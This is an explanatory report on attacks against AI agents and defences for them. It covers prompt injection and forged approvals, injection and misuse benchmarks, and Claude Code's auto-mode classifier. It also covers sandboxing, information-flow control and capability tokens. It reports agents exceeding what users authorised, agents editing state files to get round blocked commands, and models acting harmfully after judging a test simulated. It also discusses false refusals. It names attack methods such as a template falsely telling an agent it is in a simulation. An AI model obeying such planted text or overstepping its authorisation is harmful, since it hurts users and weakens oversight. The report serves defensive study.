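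Evidence from real products matters more here. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Jeong and Xing (2026) disguised false data as information that agents normally trust, such as the origin of a message or the result of a tool call. This misled browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, into clicking where the attacker wanted, and let attackers run code through Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Jeong and Xing blame the agents' failure to separate trusted data from untrusted data, which engineers can change. Cato's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot also worked by presenting the attacker's request as a routine part of the user's business.

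The same kind of failure therefore carries over to programming, browsing and office work, but the email success rates probably don't. An agent that can look up a sent message, ask a colleague or query a customer database can catch a lie in ways the test assistant couldn't. But an agent with more tools reads more material from strangers, and its mistakes can do more harm than an unwanted reply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since these tests, but newer models don't necessarily handle false provenance well, as Edelman and colleagues found with Claude Opus 5.

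## How are the safeguards tested, and how far can the results be trusted?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments mostly covered one kind of deception in one kind of work. Developers and outside researchers run many other tests on agents. Most are of two kinds, and an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. Misuse tests measure whether an agent refuses a user who wants something harmful. Injection tests measure whether an agent working for an honest user resists material planted by an outsider.

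### Tests with a harmful user

Several misuse studies build on AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). It has 110 basic tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and disinformation, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). The agent works with imitation tools, so its actions don't affect the outside world. In a disinformation task, for example, it might have to look up material with an imitation search engine and then post a false story on an imitation social network.

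*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a language model compares the run with a checklist for that task and gives a harm score between 0 and 1, with partial credit. A separate check looks for refusals in all of the agent's messages, since an agent may use a tool or two before it refuses. An agent that rarely refuses but gets a low harm score is probably willing to do harm but not competent, and a more capable model that was just as willing would be more dangerous.

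OpenAI's GPT-4o, tested early on, completed 48–55% of the harmful tasks without any jailbreak. Later benchmarks use more realistic tasks. *ASTRA* (2025) describes SafeArena, which has 250 harmful tasks for agents that browse the web, such as posting vaccine misinformation on public forums. SafePro has 275 tasks from 51 occupations, and most models acted unsafely in about half of them or more. Adding safety instructions reduced that rate by only 5–10%. Some recent models do better on their developers' own tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 refused 93.75% of 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, up from 81.70% for Opus 4.8.

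A refusal rate does not count harm that an agent causes during a task it accepts. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) measures such harm for coding agents by checking separately whether the agent finished the task and whether a particular harm occurred. The four agents it tested finished more than 95% of the tasks on average, but finished only 37.0% without the harm.

### Tests with planted material

AgentDojo, also from 2024, pairs an ordinary task from the user with a different goal for the attacker. In a banking scenario, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill that contains instructions to send money to a stranger. After the run, a program inspects the simulated bank account. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that this check distinguishes a real payment from one the agent only claims to have made.

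Each run therefore has two results: whether the agent paid the bill and whether the stranger got any money. Later benchmarks keep these results separate. AgentDyn adds 60 harder user tasks and 560 injection cases, according to *PI-Hunter* (2026). *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) explains that WASP, a benchmark for web agents, also distinguishes an agent that starts to follow the attacker from one that completes the attacker's goal. An agent that starts but doesn't finish may be safe only because it isn't capable enough to complete the attack.

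### Three measures that belong together

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the agent to take the forbidden action. It means little without the amount of legitimate work the agent completes and the number of false refusals. The table shows invented results for three agents, each facing 100 attacks and 100 legitimate tasks.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed | False refusals |
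|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Cautious | 1 | 70 | 25 |
| Permissive | 5 | 90 | 2 |

The agent that refuses everything has the lowest attack success rate but does no useful work. The choice between the other two depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. The cautious agent also failed five tasks that it had accepted, so counting only its false refusals would overestimate how much work it gets done.

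Real results have the same trade-off. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) took attacks that had succeeded against an unprotected agent and repeated them against three defences that limit what an agent can do. At most 8.3% worked again, but the agent's completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell by 18 to 32 percentage points. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

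### How a small rate grows

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, about 63% in 100, and about 87% in 200. Sending a hundred emails is easy, so a 1% success rate can be a serious weakness if nobody notices the failed attempts.

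Measured rates also rise with repeated attempts, but usually more slowly than the formula predicts. In the table, the results for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for the other two models from Anthropic's July card. The tests differ, so the rows are not a ranking of the models.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
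|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The gap probably arises because the one-attempt rate averages over easy and hard scenarios. In an extreme case, an attack might always work in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average would be 10% after one attempt and still 10% after a thousand. Operators whose agents do the vulnerable kind of work would face a much higher risk than the average, and other operators a much lower one. The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure, so an attacker who does learn could succeed more often than it predicts.

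### Forged approvals and poisoned skills

SkillSafetyBench, by Jin and colleagues, tests what agents do when an attacker has altered their working materials. Its 155 cases are based on 47 ordinary tasks, such as repairing a program or checking its components for known flaws. The user's request stays harmless, but the attacker influences the agent through skill files, helper programs, stored notes or reference documents. After each run, a program checks the agent's files and logs for specific evidence of the harmful act, such as a password the agent copied into a report. Three experts reviewed every case, and a language model's separate judgments of the runs matched the programs' results about 93–94% of the time.

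One category of six cases covers forged approvals, in which the materials claim or imply that someone has authorised an action. Jin and colleagues tested nine combinations of harness and model.

| Harness and model | All attacks that succeeded | Forged approvals that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 1 of 6 | 40.0% |
| Claude Code, GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 2 of 6 | 37.4% |
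| Codex, MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 1 of 6 | 17.4% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.7 | 34.2% | 3 of 6 | 20.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 2 of 6 | 42.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 3 of 6 | 38.7% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 6 of 6 | 39.4% |
| Kimi Code CLI, Kimi K2.5 | 49.7% | 6 of 6 | 31.0% |
| Codex, GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 3 of 6 | 36.1% |

Forged approvals succeeded in 27 of the 54 runs. With only six cases per system, a difference between two and three successes isn't meaningful, but the difference between one and six is probably real. All six cases used false approvals, so an agent that ignored every approval would get a perfect score, even though it would be frustrating to use in an office because it would ignore genuine approvals too.

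Attacks on GLM-5.1 succeeded 33.5% of the time in the Claude Code harness and 50.3% in the Codex harness, while MiniMax-M2.7 did about equally badly in both. A model's score in one harness may therefore not apply to a product that runs it in another.

Attacks that misled agents about what to trust succeeded 58.7% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for attacks on the software that runs the agents' commands. But some of GPT-5.5's low rate on the second kind came from runs that its provider stopped because of a possible cybersecurity risk, which the benchmark counted as failed attacks. The user had asked for something harmless in those runs, so stopping them also left legitimate tasks unfinished.

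Jin and colleagues compared attacked runs with clean ones for one system, Codex with GPT-5.4, on 60 cases. It fully completed 50.0% of the tasks without an attack and 31.7% with one. In some runs it completed the user's task and also did what the attacker wanted, which might leave the user with no reason to look further. On the same cases, a written policy for Codex reduced both successful attacks and completed work, and guardrails in Claude Code blocked several risky tool calls without lowering the overall attack success rate.

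### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The simplest injection tests replay prewritten attack text. This takes little effort and makes results easy to compare, but a defence can become good at blocking that text and remain weak against new attacks. In an adaptive attack, like the one on the email assistants, the attacker uses each response to refine the next attempt.

Defences can perform much worse when attackers adapt to them than they do against fixed attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a classifier called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but let 28.0% through when the attacker adapted. *AutoDojo* also found that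 some defences remained effective against adaptive attacks, especially those that rely on the design of the surrounding system.

Some recent models hold up fairly well too. Damianakis and Psounis ran four adaptive attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5, and none succeeded in more than 6.2% of the scenarios. That result depends on the attackers they chose. An automated attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat whatever worked before, so it can leave whole classes of attack untried. On one set of scenarios, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of cases, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use a particular kind of false provenance. The general attacker could have used the same technique but evidently didn't use it enough.

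Damianakis and Psounis therefore recommend reporting both how often attacks succeeded and how many techniques worked. In another study they cite, a search that kept building on successful attacks had a higher success rate than one that kept trying new approaches (45.5% against 40.0%), but it found only 24 distinct weaknesses, compared with 81. Training on repetitive attacks can also make a model more vulnerable to other kinds. When researchers trained a model on generated attacks that mostly followed two patterns, its failure rate on an unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

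Adaptive tests usually favour the attacker in other ways. In *AutoPI*, the attacker knows the user's task, learns whether each attempt worked, and faces no penalty for being caught. Few real attackers have all these advantages. The results help find weaknesses and compare defences, but they don't measure how often agents fall for attacks in ordinary use.

### What a public contest found

People can try ideas that an automated attacker misses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Gray Swan contest, in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. In one of the contest's 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The contestant controls the text of a marketing message and has to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios,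 a program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply concealed that action.

The UK government's AI Security Institute helped design and sponsor the contest, and staff from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) co-wrote the report. The organisers keep most of the attacks from the public but give both bodies the full set, so they can study how agents get hijacked in more detail than most outsiders can.

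The success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% depend on what counts as an attempt. Contestants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. The 8,648 that succeeded were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but contestants beat it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37.

The organisers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, whereas none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark made from attacks on weak models will therefore overstate the safety of a strong one. The most widely successful template falsely told the agent that it was in a simulation. With small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

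More capable models weren't reliably safer. The correlation between the models' scores on a science test and their resistance to attack was weak enough to be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more. They gave each attacker a single turn and turned off extended reasoning in most models, so the results may not carry over to long tasks or to models that reason before they act.

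### Injection results in system cards

Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 reports results on a newer benchmark from Gray Swan, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic adopted it because its models had nearly perfect scores on the previous one. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company. The rates for the three versions of GPT-5.6 ranged from 20.0% to 43.9%.

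These numbers are good evidence that Opus 5 resists this set of attacks, but the set is fixed, and the contestants who wrote it were attacking other models. The card says that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't comparable because that model was in the contest. By the same reasoning, Opus 5 might do worse against people who could practise on it. In Anthropic's favour, it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while some competitors' public services may have had them.

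The card also warns that fixed tests can give false confidence, and it reports a harder test for coding agents in which an automated attacker gets 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios.

| Model, with extended reasoning | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success | Attempts, with probes on | Scenarios, with probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
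| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8, and the probes that screen tool results helped both models. Despite the 0.56% figure, the attacker still got through in about a third of the scenarios. Anthropic calls this test adaptive, but the attacker learned its methods on earlier models and then applied them to Opus 5. An attacker trained on Opus 5 itself might do better.

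Results also vary with the kind of work. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment, while attacks through a graphical interface succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. Anthropic reports that improved safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 in a web browser from 8.0% to 1.4%. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but 129 scenarios can't establish a rate of zero. Even if they were a random sample of real situations, up to about 2.3% of those situations could still be vulnerable, at the 95% confidence level.

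### What the tests leave out

The designers of most tests decide in advance whether a claim is true. In a misuse test, they label each request as malicious or legitimate, which works for a plainly criminal request but not for one like the consultant's network scan. Every approval in SkillSafetyBench is false, which avoids the problem but means the benchmark can't measure how often an agent rejects a real approval.

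A better design would use pairs of cases with identical requests but different facts. A record outside the conversation, such as a list of current testing contracts, would confirm the claim in only one case. The agent would pass only if it scanned in that case and declined in the other. The paired-email experiments came close to this, because the user's own instructions settled whether the agent could reply. The designers could also remove the record to see which mistake the developer had preferred, since no agent could then reliably get both cases right.

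Each test case for projects that attackers split across sessions has to cover more than one session. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't cover long deployments in which skills change. To close this gap, a tester could simulate several weeks of traffic on a whole service. A few accounts would belong to attackers with divided projects, and many more to honest users who need the same pieces. The tester would score the service by the share of attackers' projects it stopped before the last piece and the number of honest accounts it flagged. To test lasting memory, the tester could plant a false note in one session and measure its effect several sessions later, after the agent has condensed its records.

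A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. It might be more careful, which would make the safeguards look better than they are. It might also be less careful, as when Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions in a recreated incident after stating that the environment was simulated. Testers could run each case with more and fewer signs that it is artificial, report the difference, and compare the results with what monitors find in real use. Dziemian and colleagues took a step in this direction by building their coding scenarios from real projects and transcripts. But if a test is realistic enough to convince the model that it is on a live network, someone needs to check that it isn't, and nobody did this properly before the break-ins during Anthropic's tests.

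Finally, developers grade many of these tests themselves. They choose the attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards, and they can change the test between releases. Anthropic reported in its July card that Opus 5 refused 89.0% of malicious coding requests, but its September card gives 83.6% for the same model on what appears to be the same kind of test. Anthropic warns in the July card that updates to the evaluation change older models' results. This 5.4-point difference is larger than the gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in July, so comparing models across cards could easily rank them in the wrong order. Results from outside studies are also hard to combine because, as Baek and colleagues found, the studies use different measures and seldom test defences adaptively.

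The contest reduced one source of bias by hiding the models' names from contestants. But developers helped design it and received the attacks on their own models. They can use these attacks to fix weaknesses, but also to train a model that resists similar attacks and not new ones. An independent tester could keep some attacks secret and write new ones for each release, while keeping part of the test unchanged so that results can be compared. It could test the product both as sold and with the outer safeguards off, and publish together the number of attempts, the scenarios in which attacks succeeded, the legitimate work completed and the false refusals. The developer would have to cooperate, because only it can provide a version without the outer safeguards.

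## Which protections work outside the model?

Even the most resistant models in these tests sometimes did what an attacker wanted, so operators can add protections that still work after an attacker has deceived the model. Some limit what the agent can reach, and others require a separate decision before the agent's chosen action takes effect. All of them slow the agent down or stop some legitimate work.

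### Limiting what the agent can reach

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. An agent that summarises documents, for example, doesn't need permission to send email. Isolation enforces such limits by running the agent in a restricted environment. If a planted sentence causes an isolated agent to try to send files to a stranger, the environment blocks the connection, and this protection doesn't depend on the agent recognising the deception.

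Maiti describes a design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. Each agent runs in a container under gVisor, a program that intercepts the agent's requests to the operating system, so a malicious command can damage little beyond the container. The agent reaches outside services through a separate program, which holds the access keys and adds them to the agent's requests. Someone who takes over the agent can therefore misuse the connection but can't steal the key. Network rules also restrict each type of agent to a short list of addresses.

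These protections add little computing overhead. Opening a connection takes 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, while the model needs 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files takes 20 to 40% longer. Upkeep is the bigger burden, because services change their network addresses and developers keep needing exceptions. Maiti also found that the company's machines had become inconsistent over time, with some missing security measures that others had.

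Coding agents have similar options. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes an optional sandbox in Claude Code that restricts commands' access to files and the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and some work needs access that the sandbox blocks.

Isolation also can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs. An agent with permission to email customers can email them something false. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, data left through an address that Microsoft had approved.

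### Asking a person

The harness can pause before a risky action and wait for the user's approval. This can expose a forged permission, but only if the user reads the prompt. People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most commands are safe, so these rates don't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research firm run an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. In each session, the experiment replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

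The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an engineer guarding a live database might do better. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. But the stakes were the same throughout, so low stakes alone don't explain why testers did worse after more prompts.

Asking users for approval less often, and about bigger decisions, may help. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections presumably have nothing to do with safety, but the higher rate suggests that people do read plans.

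### Asking a second model

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, approves actions in the user's place. Some actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, need no approval. The classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of helper agents.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so they can't sway the classifier, and removes tool results because outsiders can plant text in them. A false claim in a document can therefore mislead the agent without reaching the classifier. If the agent then tries to upload a password file to an unfamiliar address, the classifier finds no permission from the user. But when the agent acts on a job number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the number came from a real query or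 the agent invented it.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower review rechecks what the filter blocked. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Excessive actions missed | Data leaks missed |
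|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false refusals but let more dangerous actions through. The 17% is uncertain because the sample had only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but overestimated what the user had permitted. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

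Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the paid testers did. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two groups of users may have been doing different work and a model graded the harm.

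Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because on average only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models without auto mode. The effect of automatic review is easier to see in OpenAI's Codex, where it reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the auto mode result. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that a researcher later got past auto mode in three or four out of five runs, depending on the setup.

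### An independent test of auto mode

Tallam's paper on authorization cites a test in which auto mode, Claude Code's permission system, missed 81% of violations. The test comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine infrastructure work that made the user's goal clear but not the limits, such as which systems the request covered or how much damage was acceptable. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each of auto mode's decisions with their own judgement of what the user had authorised.

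Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8% of all the actions were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never reviews. Anthropic exempts these edits because programmers can inspect and reverse them later. But when the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that records the state of a system.

The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did review. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so in these cases a block was no sign that the action had exceeded the user's permission.

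Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose difficult cases. Since the requests were ambiguous, some users might also have been happy with actions that the researchers counted as violations. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers used clearly dangerous commands, which probably explains much of the difference between its 89% success rate and the rate Ji and colleagues found. Auto mode seems good at recognising obviously destructive commands but poor at working out what a vague permission covers.

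Anthropic's August post describes several repairs, though it doesn't mention the study. The classifier now gets more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It is also designed never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets outside the company. After some of these changes, its miss rate on artificial attacks by Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were malicious rather than merely ambiguous, so the result doesn't show how auto mode would now handle Ji and colleagues' requests.

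*Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of approval systems from October, reports that file edits in the working folder were still exempt from the classifier in the version it tested. Its own approach evaluates commands by their consequences and undoes those it blocks, so it can restore a deleted file but can't recall a sent email.

By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

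### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Approval comes after the agent has read untrusted text and decided what to do. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, prevents the text from influencing the plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL divides the work between two models.

One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material and extracts items such as a name or a date. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools. An instruction hidden in an email can change the item that the second model extracts, but it can't add a step to the plan.

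A wrong value can still do harm, for example if it is the account number for a payment. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a set of rules before each tool call.

Computer scientists call this information-flow control, and it is much older than language models. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Every value has one label for trust and another for secrecy. A value made from two others, *x* and *y*, takes the stricter label of each kind:

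trust(*x*, *y*) = trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted

readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Two rules use these labels. An action with serious consequences may depend only on trusted data, and the agent may send data only to people allowed to read it.

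Nobody can tell which part of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so FIDES gives the answer the strictest labels of anything in the prompt. One untrusted email could then block every important action for the rest of the task. To avoid this, FIDES stores the email in a variable, and the planning model sees the variable's name but not its contents. FIDES can also have a separate model answer a yes-or-no question about the email. An attacker can make that answer wrong but can't use it to pass on instructions, so the operator may choose to accept the answer.

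### A payment to a new account

Suppose a user tells his assistant to pay the October invoice from Northgate, a supplier. The assistant finds an email that gives the amount as £4,200, says that Northgate has changed banks, and includes a new account number. The claim about the new bank account may be false, even though the email contains no hidden command.

| Data | Where it came from | Label |
|---|---|---|
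| Request to pay Northgate's October invoice | The user | Trusted |
| Northgate's old account number | The user's list of saved payees | Trusted |
| Amount of £4,200 | The email | Untrusted |
| New account number | The email | Untrusted |

The plan is to find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. The model that reads the email extracts both numbers, and the software labels them untrusted. Before it makes the payment, the software checks a rule, which Nikolaou and colleagues write roughly like this:

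send money ⇒ not (recipient untrusted or amount untrusted)

The payment breaks the rule in both respects, so the software stops it. A more convincing email would make no difference, because the rule doesn't depend on its wording. Having a model summarise the email wouldn't help the attacker either, since a summary of untrusted text is also untrusted.

The software stops the payment even if Northgate really has changed banks, because the labels record where the account number came from, not whether it is correct. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the user can then approve this one payment or endorse the data, which changes its label to trusted. Endorsing an email that lists ten tasks saves time, because the user answers one question instead of ten, but it also marks as trusted anything else an attacker wrote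 in the email. For a payment, the user would be safer endorsing only the account number, after phoning Northgate to confirm it on a number they already had.

The user can then add the new account to his saved payees, so that it counts as trusted next time. But this rule will also stop the next payment, because the amount will still come from an email. An operator could relax the rule for known payees up to a set amount. A forged invoice might then cause an overpayment, but the money would go to the real Northgate.

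### What data tracking costs

FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo when its rules were switched on. Kolluri and colleagues report that defences of this type can reduce the share of completed tasks by up to 30%. They consider this comparison unfair because it counts a task as failed if the protected agent would have needed to ask a person, while the unprotected agent acts without asking.

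One test of FIDES measured how many tasks an agent could finish without approval if it had to ask about every action that its rules didn't clear. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent with no data tracking had to ask before every consequential action and finished 24.3% of the tasks alone. FIDES, which tracks data, finished 50.1%. A version of FIDES that also gave the planning model the rules, so that it could avoid breaking them, finished 59.1%.

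No attack succeeded in these tests either, but Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would review each blocked action and reject the malicious ones. Most of Anthropic's testers did not. People may pay more attention when they get fewer prompts, but the guarantee doesn't cover a user who approves the Northgate payment without checking it.

Data tracking also depends on correct labels. If a fraudster has already got his account into the list of saved payees, the software will treat it as trusted. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES controls only direct copying, so an outsider who can observe which tools the agent calls may still learn a little from its choices. The labels also don't stop a model from misunderstanding an honest request.

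Some rules concern the order of events rather than a single value. A security team might require approval from its incident responders before an agent disconnects a computer. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the agent tried to disconnect the computer, possibly after hours of work. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before the agent starts and reports what is missing to the planning model, which can then add the step. It sometimes rejects a safe plan because it has to simplify loops in the plan's code to check them.

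### Passing authority between agents

When one agent gives work to another, the first agent's instruction becomes part of the second agent's context. In Claude Code, a helper agent receives the main agent's instruction as if the user had written it, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the instruction before the helper starts, while it can still be compared with the user's own words. The classifier checks the helper's actions again when the helper returns its work.

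Another approach is to pass on authority in a form that software can verify. Tallam argues that every delegation should be explicit, limited in scope and open to audit. One of the designs in Tallam's survey uses capability tokens, which apply the idea behind Hardy's capabilities to chains of agents. A token states who granted the authority and what it covers. An agent can pass on a narrower version but can't widen it. For the consultant's network scan, the tokens might look like this:

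| Holder | Addresses | Permitted actions | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | The 200 in the contract | Scan and test for weaknesses | 5,000 requests |
| Scanning agent | 50 of the 200 | Scan only | 500 requests |
| Reporting agent | None | Read the scan results | 20 requests |

Suppose the scanning agent reads a document saying that the owner has added a neighbouring range of addresses to the job. The agent may believe this and try to scan them. The software that controls its network connection checks the token, which doesn't cover those addresses, and blocks the scan. Even if the document is right, the scan stays blocked until the owner issues a new token.

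These checks needn't slow an agent down. Tallam reports that the tokens' designer measured 0.049 milliseconds per check and that the system rejected all 600 attempts to defeat it. Deciding what each token should allow is harder, because an agent often discovers partway through a task that it needs something else.

The tokens in the table expire after a set number of requests because agents work so fast. If a token lasts *T* seconds and an agent makes *v* requests per second, the agent can make up to *v* × *T* requests after the owner withdraws permission. At ten requests per second, a one-minute token allows 600. If the agent must renew its token after every 20 requests, it can make at most 20, however fast it works. Tallam cites an analysis in which a limit of this kind reduced unauthorised operations by a factor of 120.

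Authority can also spread without an attacker. Tallam describes a business platform where users worked in separate workspaces. When the software failed to connect a user's session to a workspace, it fell back to a general login with wider access. In another case, the software reported that it had set up the restricted session when it hadn't. The engineers fixed both faults by making the request fail whenever the restriction failed. Both cases come from one platform, but they show why a token needs checking each time an agent uses it, not only when it is issued.

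Tallam thinks a system also needs protections that tokens don't provide, such as limits on what an agent may reveal by combining permitted datasets. None of the surveyed designs meets all seven of Tallam's requirements, and nobody yet knows whether engineers can combine the designs without creating new weaknesses.

### When the owner is the attacker

These protections can't stop an attacker who owns the agent, because the owner chooses which addresses the agent can reach, issues its tokens, and answers its requests for approval. Both Microsoft papers explicitly treat the user as trusted. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, a person approved each major step, as good practice recommends, but that person worked for the attackers.

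Auto mode has the same limit, since its classifier treats users' messages as evidence of what they permit. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access such defences leave open, found that auto mode allowed every action tested when the instruction came from the user's input. Anthropic's list of actions the classifier should never approve does little to remove this limit, because users can turn auto mode off or run the commands themselves.

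Tokens would help against a dishonest owner only if the target system required one issued by the network's real owner. An intruder looks for systems with a flaw that lets him in without permission, so he would seldom need a token. The developer of a hosted model can still block the work or close the account, whatever permissions the dishonest owner has set, but it may have little to judge him by beyond what he has typed.

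## Should powerful abilities depend on proof of who the user is?

Developers can check users beforehand and loosen the safeguards for those who pass, instead of relying on what users type. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this for security professionals, whose legitimate work often looks like an attack. OpenAI began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations that secure critical software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

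Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that, to the company's knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough to release such a model widely, and that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, it chose strong safeguards and accepted more false refusals.

### What the programmes check and unlock

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access, which replaced a single tier in October. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, according to the company's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

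| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
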